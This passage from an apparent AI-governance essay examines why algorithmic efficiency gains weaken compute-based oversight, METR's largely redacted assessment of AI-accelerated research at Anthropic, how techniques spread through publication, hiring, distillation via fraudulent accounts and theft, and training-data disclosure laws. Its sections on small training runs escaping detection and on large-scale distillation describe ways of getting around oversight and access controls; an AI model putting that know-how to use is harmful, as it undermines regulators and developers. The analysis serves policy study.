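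An efficiency gain is hard to see, and it can also make later training runs harder to see. The cluster in the example falls below the 10-megawatt line once the compute needed for the same capability drops by a factor of 2.9. This takes about 17 months at the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for pretraining, 2.1-fold a year, and less than six months at Epoch AI's broader estimate of 10-fold a year. These figures are for matching an existing capability with a 100-day run on the same kind of chip. The largest runs may keep growing.

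Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion for international agreements. They divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling what known chips do, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, they argue, the search for hidden chips fails first. A small site looks like an ordinary building, employs few people and leaves few records, and inspectors have many more buildings to consider. The other two tasks are less affected because inspectors can track and monitor each chip individually, however small the forbidden run. They assessed only technical feasibility, not whether governments and companies would accept such close inspection.

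On-chip meters, the response to shrinking footprints that their argument suggests, are five and a half years from wide use even on the fastest schedule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.1 each year, it would fall about 60-fold in that time. Even a perfect meter would count only FLOP, not how much capability the developer got from each one.

### Indirect signs of progress

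Outsiders can still infer from the models that companies release that methods have improved. They usually compare benchmark scores with estimated training compute and attribute to software whatever the compute cannot explain. Any error in the compute estimate then becomes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. If two models released a year apart were each trained on the cluster described above, but the chips achieved 30% of their peak in one run and 50% in the other, an outsider who assumed equal compute would be wrong by a factor of 1.7. That is a large error, since typical estimates of a year's pretraining progress are between a factor of 2 and 3.

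Outsiders can track capabilities without estimating compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that steepens over time, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. But reasoning models combine new methods with extra compute for reinforcement learning and for answering, so this finding does not show how much the methods contributed. The capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

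Prices are another clue, because a company that can run an equally capable model with less compute can charge less. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competitors undercut one another. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that competition from open-weight models can push the price of AI below its value to customers.

When a small new model matches a large old one, the evidence of progress is clearer, but it comes late. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, for instance, gives an average over the five years from 2020 to 2025 and cannot show when the gains occurred. Distillation may also explain part of a small model's performance.

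All these signs depend on what companies choose to release, and companies may use their best models internally for months before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an example from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and that the pace of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Scores from unreleased models made that account much harder to defend, but they became public only because Anthropic let an outside evaluator see them.

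### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evaluator was METR, which also analysed OpenAI's loss data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look any outsider has published at how fast a leading company's research is moving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

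*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. METR still called its access unprecedented. It included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and forecasts for a future model.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

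That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed moved the result anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The case for a figure near 2 therefore depends heavily on evidence that METR could not publish.

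METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason progress had sped up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A regulator who tracked only the growth of Anthropic's training compute would therefore have seen no sign of the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for algorithms. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Call the growth rate of compute c and the old growth rate of efficiency m. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, the new rate of efficiency growth m′ must satisfy

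c + m′ = 2(c + m), which gives m′ / m = 2 + c / m

If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, efficiency must now be growing three times as fast as before. If efficiency contributed twice as much as compute, it must be growing 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, assuming software caused the whole acceleration, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because it may not have. Readers have to infer this because METR's own estimates of algorithmic progress were among the material Anthropic removed.

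Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and might help rival companies speed up their own work.

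In an earlier risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version missed this difference, which mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

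### Proof of a gain can give the gain away

A developer can prove how much compute it used with invoices, chip counts and power records, without revealing anything about its methods to competitors. To prove that a new method halves the compute needed, the developer has to let someone examine the method or see detailed results from it, and anyone who can then run the method has acquired it.

Even partial information can help a competitor. If a company disclosed that a large gain had come from pretraining rather than reinforcement learning, other companies would know where to look. METR found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. If Anthropic's explanation is right, full publication would have let the public check the acceleration but also helped other companies accelerate.

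Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the redaction this reason justifies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, in remarks Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Commercial interest and concern for safety would each lead a company to remove much the same material, so an outsider cannot separate the two motives without reading what was removed.

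Under METR's compromise, a few trusted people saw the evidence and published their conclusions. METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one team member a job during their discussions, which the team member declined. Anthropic kept some control over the scope of the review, and halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and other research.

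Others have already drawn large conclusions from figures they cannot check. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, and therefore forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

A government could go further than METR by demanding the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, so that the company could no longer veto what investigators see. The dilemma would remain, because officials would then hold valuable secrets that could leak, and the public would still have to trust their summary.

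Full access would not settle every question either. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. One researcher there said AI tools let people test ideas they would once have skipped, while another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

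## How techniques spread: publication, staff movement, copying and theft

A company that can hide a technique from regulators may still fail to keep it from competitors, whose staff can rebuild an idea from a hint and who can hire the people who came up with it. A government gains little by trying to withhold a technique from competitors if they usually catch up within months, but the attempt might be worthwhile if catching up takes years.

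### Why a technique is hard to withhold

A technique can be very small. In February 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method called GRPO ("group relative policy optimisation"). Earlier methods trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. DeepSeek dispensed with it. Under GRPO the model writes a group of answers to the same question, a scoring program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, and the developer computes

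Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If the model writes four answers, and the only correct one gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, A is about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. An engineer who already has a working reinforcement learning system can make this change in a few lines of code.

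Techniques are non-rival, so copying one also leaves nothing missing for its original holder to notice. A company that loses a thousand chips will notice at the next stock-take, but DeepSeek still had GRPO after other laboratories adopted it.

Secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them, and the staff who carry out a large training run have to know how it works. Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a 5% chance of taking it to a competitor in a given year. The chance that n people all keep it for the year is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% for 20 people and 8% for 50. The 5% is invented, and real departures are not independent, since colleagues often leave together. The most doubtful assumption is that a competitor benefits as soon as one informed person arrives.

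### Publication

For most of the field's recent history, techniques spread through open publication, and nobody needed to leak them. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in March 2022. A year later, the chip company Cerebras released a family of open models trained at roughly the ratio DeepMind recommended, 20 tokens per parameter.

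DeepSeek has continued the practice. In May 2024 it described multi-head latent attention, which saves memory whenever a model is used by compressing the information the model stores about earlier tokens as it writes. Moonshot, a rival Chinese developer, built the method into its Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025. Delays like these are upper limits on how long copying takes, because they are measured to a model's release, and the company may have had the method working long before then.

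Reasoning models are a better test, because OpenAI did not publish how it made the first one. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model out by 20 November, and Alibaba and Google released theirs before the end of the year. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 at 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score, which is exactly the time between the releases of OpenAI's preview and R1. Copying was even faster once DeepSeek had explained the method. Within a week, a group at Berkeley had reproduced its central effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing.

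Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, notes that several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Even if that is true, the lag from discovery to copy was longer, since OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

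In an older case, from biology, DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general outline of DeepMind's design but not the specific architecture, loss functions or training innovations, which DeepMind published on the same day the academics published theirs. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the training compute.

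In both cases, the followers may have benefited most from learning that the goal was reachable. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory succeeds, others put serious effort into a problem they might have thought hopeless. A company cannot hide that the goal is reachable once it sells a product that reaches it.

Leading laboratories seem to publish less than they did. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the number of training tokens. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, gave the companies it covers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024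 and 40 in 2025, though the researchers revised their criteria between the two editions. This evidence is about disclosure in general, since nobody outside a laboratory can count the techniques it has decided not to publish.

Companies that release a model's weights often withhold details of how they trained the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it and inspect its architecture, but would still have to work out how to train its successor. There are exceptions, such as a public consortium in Switzerland that, according to Mozilla, released weights, data and training code together.

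Openness also changes with business strategy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in July 2024. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow "eventually". Baidu moved toward open models after the release of R1 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

### Staff movement

Published papers mostly describe what worked. A researcher who has spent two years at a leading laboratory also knows what failed, which small experiments misled people about large training runs, and the early signs of a failing run. Much of this knowledge is not written down.

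Spending on experiments gives some idea of what the knowledge is worth. Epoch AI finds that AI laboratories use most of the compute they buy for research and development on experiments rather than final training runs. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that could in principle save money by copying what others have found. A new hire who knows which experiments to skip therefore saves the employer part of its largest research cost, and outsiders would find the saving hard to detect.

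In the summer of 2025, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited heavily from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals at very high pay. This is the closest thing the field has to an experiment in buying know-how, since Meta already had the money and chips and presumably lacked only the people. About nine months later, Epoch AI still considered the outcome unknown because the group's next-generation model had not appeared. Even a very large transfer of staff, then, did not produce a leading model within a few weeks.

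Researchers also move in both directions, which limits how much any one laboratory gains. Epoch AI notes that some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company, and that there is a steady flow from universities, which have little compute, to companies that have a great deal. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI and helped to found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The richest employers have an advantage because they pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

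California law makes it easy for researchers to move between companies. Many leading American laboratories are there, and a rule from 1872 voids almost any contract that stops a person from joining a competitor. Since 2024 the state has also refused to recognise such non-compete clauses in contracts signed elsewhere. In Britain employers can enforce them if they are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff for up to a year. Its willingness to pay researchers not to work for that long suggests it expects their know-how to lose much of its value within a year.

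Employers in California can still sue over trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, and accused him of copying confidential files before he took a job at OpenAI. The court soon issued a temporary order that barred Li from generative AI work there, which had much the same effect as the non-compete clauses that California forbids. xAI then sued OpenAI and alleged a wider campaign of poaching. A federal judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong.

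The two suits suggest that the law works better against copied files than against remembered ideas. Copying files leaves a record of who did it and when, and a judge can order someone to return them. There is no comparable remedy for what an engineer remembers, and an employer who wants to prove that a rival used a remembered idea would need to see the rival's training code.

### Distillation

A competitor can also learn from the finished model. In the original form of distillation, the developer runs the same text through a strong "teacher" model and a weaker "student". At each position the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer adjusts the student to reduce

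loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The student thus learns the teacher's second and third choices as well as its first. Epoch AI points out that most of what people now call distillation is cruder. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, so the student has to learn from the one token the teacher wrote, v*:

loss = −log p_student(v*)

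This is the ordinary pretraining loss, with the teacher's answers in place of web pages.

In distillation, a developer collects questions, sends them to a teacher model, discards the poor answers, and trains a student model on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it indefinitely.

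The computing involved is tiny. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, it used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Its students were mainly Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, some 4,500 times as many. By the usual formula, one pass over the examples with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

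At 30% of peak speed, thirty H100s would finish the training in a day. This excludes the compute used to generate the answers, but that work runs on the teacher's hardware, where it looks like any other customer's use. None of the methods for spotting large training runs would detect it.

Epoch AI reports scores for R1 and the models distilled from it on competition mathematics (AIME and the easier MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The sizes are the number of parameters each model uses per token.

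| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so anyone who tested it only on MATH, the easier benchmark, would think the copy nearly complete. Epoch AI distrusts large efficiency gains measured on one benchmark for the same reason. It guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, probably less than tenfold.

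Distillation passes ability to the student model, but the teacher's answers do not reveal its architecture, training data or reinforcement learning setup. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a developer who wants a model to reason well across many kinds of task probably still has to build practice environments and let the model learn by trial and error. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

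American companies and officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models at scale. In February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax's share, at least 10 million exchanges, might have yielded 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of.

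The American government joined the accusations that September with a joint cybersecurity advisory. In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six firms and described distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy. The agencies said the firms had reached the American models through proxies, resellers that disguise who the customer is, and premium subscriptions that whole teams share. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of the month.

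China dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article by Chen and Zhang (2026) in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used way to compress models and the accusations an attempt to kick away the ladder. Anthropic and the American agencies also call distillation legitimate in itself, but they object to the false accounts, breach of contract and scale. AsiaOne reports that in private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment.

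The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese companies' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. ByteDance might eventually help settle this. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance is not among the six companies on the security agencies' list. But it differs from those six in other ways too, so its progress alone cannot show how much distillation helped them.

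A teacher model is easier to withhold than a published method, because its owner can close accounts or offer the model only to chosen customers. But the owner then loses sales, and rivals keep any answers they have already collected.

### Theft and leaks

The clearest documented case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He continued for about a year while also working with technology companies in China, and Google discovered the copying only in late 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files ran to thousands of pages, perhaps because they mostly described the chips, networks and software of Google's AI supercomputers, which could not be reduced to a few lines of code.

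The New York Times reported in 2024 that an outside hacker had read OpenAI employees' discussions of their technology on an internal forum in early 2023, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

Somebody noticed and disclosed these cases, so they provide little evidence of how common theft is. Some analysts assume it is common enough to matter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

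### How far open-weight models lag

The results of this spread are usually measured by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Raschka counts the days from when a closed model with an equal or better score first became publicly available to when the open model's weights were released, using an index made for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

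The size of the lag depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed after that. The lag will grow daily until someone releases a better open model.

The choice of test matters even more:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
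| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI's four-month average is equivalent to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and its *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months. The October 2026 figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. The longer lag on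 private tests is probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and a model trained on another model's answers may do best on familiar kinds of question.

A short lag does not show that techniques spread quickly, because a developer can also catch up by buying chips or distilling. For example, suppose leading companies' training compute grows 4-fold each year and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Their effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, so they have about 1.9 times (12^0.25) as much as a follower three months behind.

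Suppose the follower has copied all the leader's methods perfectly but uses a tenth of its training compute. It should lag by log 10 / log 12 years, or about eleven months. If the measured lag is three months, something else accounts for a factor of about five. It might be distillation, which Epoch AI guesses gives a several-fold saving. The follower might also have better methods than the leader, have tuned its model to the tests, or have more compute than outsiders think. A developer with poor methods and plenty of chips could also lag by three months.

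The measured lag may also understate how far followers are behind the best existing methods. It starts on the day a closed model went on sale, and Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### How far secrecy and skill slow copying

Sastry and colleagues gave algorithms a low rating for excludability. That rating is arguably too low, because using a technique takes more than knowing about it.

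Epoch AI points out that a laboratory that understood a rival's innovation on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving during that time. Before starting the run, the laboratory would also have to find out which version of the idea works.

Many improvements are also hard to transfer. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a good part of the progress consists of optimisations for a particular combination of hardware and model size, which engineers have to keep redoing as the combination changes. Someone who obtained those optimisations but used different chips would have to redo much of the work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback. A competitor could copy that method but would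 still need millions of users of its own to match a large laboratory.

Even when developers still published a good deal, their papers may have left out important sources of efficiency. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares DeepMind's Gopher with the models Cerebras later released. Gopher matched them on a test of common-sense reasoning with roughly a tenth of the compute. It should have been less efficient, because it predated the published Chinchilla recipe that Cerebras followed. The comment identifies no obvious explanation in DeepMind's paper. This evidence is one benchmark in an informal comment that an AI model largely drafted. DeepMind also trained Gopher on text it had assembled itself and did not release, so better data may account for much of the difference. Either way, the paper left out something that greatly reduced the compute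 needed.

OpenAI, however, kept the method behind its reasoning models secret, and the method was both new and more valuable than almost any other recent advance, yet it stayed exclusive for only about ten weeks, until DeepSeek's first preview. Secrecy probably protects many small improvements better than one big idea, because competitors have to find and test each small improvement separately, whereas they can learn where to look from seeing a big idea succeed.

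Fast copying doesn't necessarily erase a leader's advantage. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, and notes that the leaders copy too. It cites an economic study of firms in general, in which a 10% rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2–3%.

Better evidence would separate the effect of methods from other factors, such as compute and distillation. The most direct test would have two laboratories train models with the same amount of compute, without distillation, and compare the results. Repeating the test every year would show how large a leader's advantage in technique is and how quickly it fades. Companies could also tell a trusted evaluator when they first got a technique working, so that researchers could measure the delay from discovery instead of from release. Without such cooperation,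 outsiders can watch what happens when circumstances change, for example when a leading company stops offering its best model to the public. If open-weight models then fall further behind on private tests, much of their progress was coming from distillation. If the lag stays the same, their progress was coming from other sources.

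## Where data falls between compute and algorithms

A laboratory that learns a rival's method still needs training data. Some data is freely available online, and some sits in private archives whose owners can refuse to share it. This makes it harder to rate how governable data is than to rate compute or algorithms. Most laws that cover data were written to protect authors and privacy, not to control what AI systems can do.

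### What a count of tokens leaves out

Developers measure text data in tokens, as they measure compute in FLOPs, but tokens are a less consistent unit because companies split text differently. Token counts also measure volume, not quality. A model would learn far less from ten trillion tokens of duplicated advertisements than from ten trillion tokens of varied, well-written prose. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from better data came without any increase in training compute.

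In other respects data is more like an algorithm. At about four bytes per token, ten trillion tokens take up 40 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives. A ten-gigabit connection can transfer them in about nine hours, and the original owner still has the data.

### Four kinds of training data

Public web text is the easiest training data to obtain and the hardest to withhold. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, gives away an archive of billions of pages, so a developer does not need its own crawler, a program that visits websites and copies them. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawler operators can ignore it. Site owners can also block crawlers outright. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began doing this by default for new customers in July 2025. Blocking does not remove copies that already exist.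 OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a collection period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026, so a site that blocked the company's crawler in 2025 may still have years of its pages in the training data.

Owners of licensed or proprietary collections have more control. A publisher can sell its archive to one developer and refuse another, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has conversations that no competitor can crawl. Outsiders see little of this material. OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no on the European disclosure form's question about whether it had bought licences from rightsholders, and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

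Synthetic data is text, images or other material that a developer generates with a model, sometimes by distillation. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with specialised models that it did not name, to make some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. A company can deny competitors the data its best model would produce by keeping that model private, but nobody can withhold synthetic data from a developer that has a strong model of its own. The number of tokens is especially uninformative for synthetic data, since a developer can generate another trillion by running its model for longer.

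Tokens are a very poor measure of the task environments used in reinforcement learning. An environment combines a task, a simulated workplace such as a code repository, and a program that scores the result. The model produces its own training text by attempting the task. If a model attempts each of 1,000 tasks 64 times and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 1.28 billion tokens. Doubling the number of attempts would double that total without adding any tasks. Counting tasks is not much better, because an expert may need a week to build one, while a script may produce another in seconds.

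Environments are fairly easy to withhold, since developers build them privately or commission them from specialist firms. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The start-up Prime Intellect, though, runs a public library of free ones.

### What the disclosure laws have revealed

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on sale when the requirement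 began have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives developers three size ranges to choose from for text data: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and the top one has no upper limit. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources or how developers curate their data.

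Large developers were slow to comply with the duty to publish summaries of their training content. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They graded four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. The Swiss project Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Microsoft got a D and an F. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. By August, AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The prospect of fines probably did more to get summaries published than the legal duty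 alone.

The summaries can be very general. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked the largest size category, named Common Crawl as its only large public dataset, and gave the types of the most important sites it had crawled, such as "legal and government resources". It is unclear whether that is enough, because a footnote in the European Commission's notice calls for a list of the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, but the main text asks for a narrative summary. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) noted that companies also did not know whether to rank sites separately for text, images and video, or how to measure the size of their content.

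A complete summary could still be false. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may check that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used particular works. Blankvoort and colleagues could mark an answer as vague or missing, but they had no dataset to compare it with. The AI Office has begun to question developers directly, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

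California's law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 and covers twelve topics, including the sources of the data, its copyright status and the use of synthetic data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs and gives the size of its datasets as "trillions of tokens". Because the summary describes every model together, readers cannot tell what changed from one model to the next.

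The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that its datasets were trade secrets and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Anthropic made a similar argument when it redacted METR's findings. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remained in force.

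### Copyright as a brake on data

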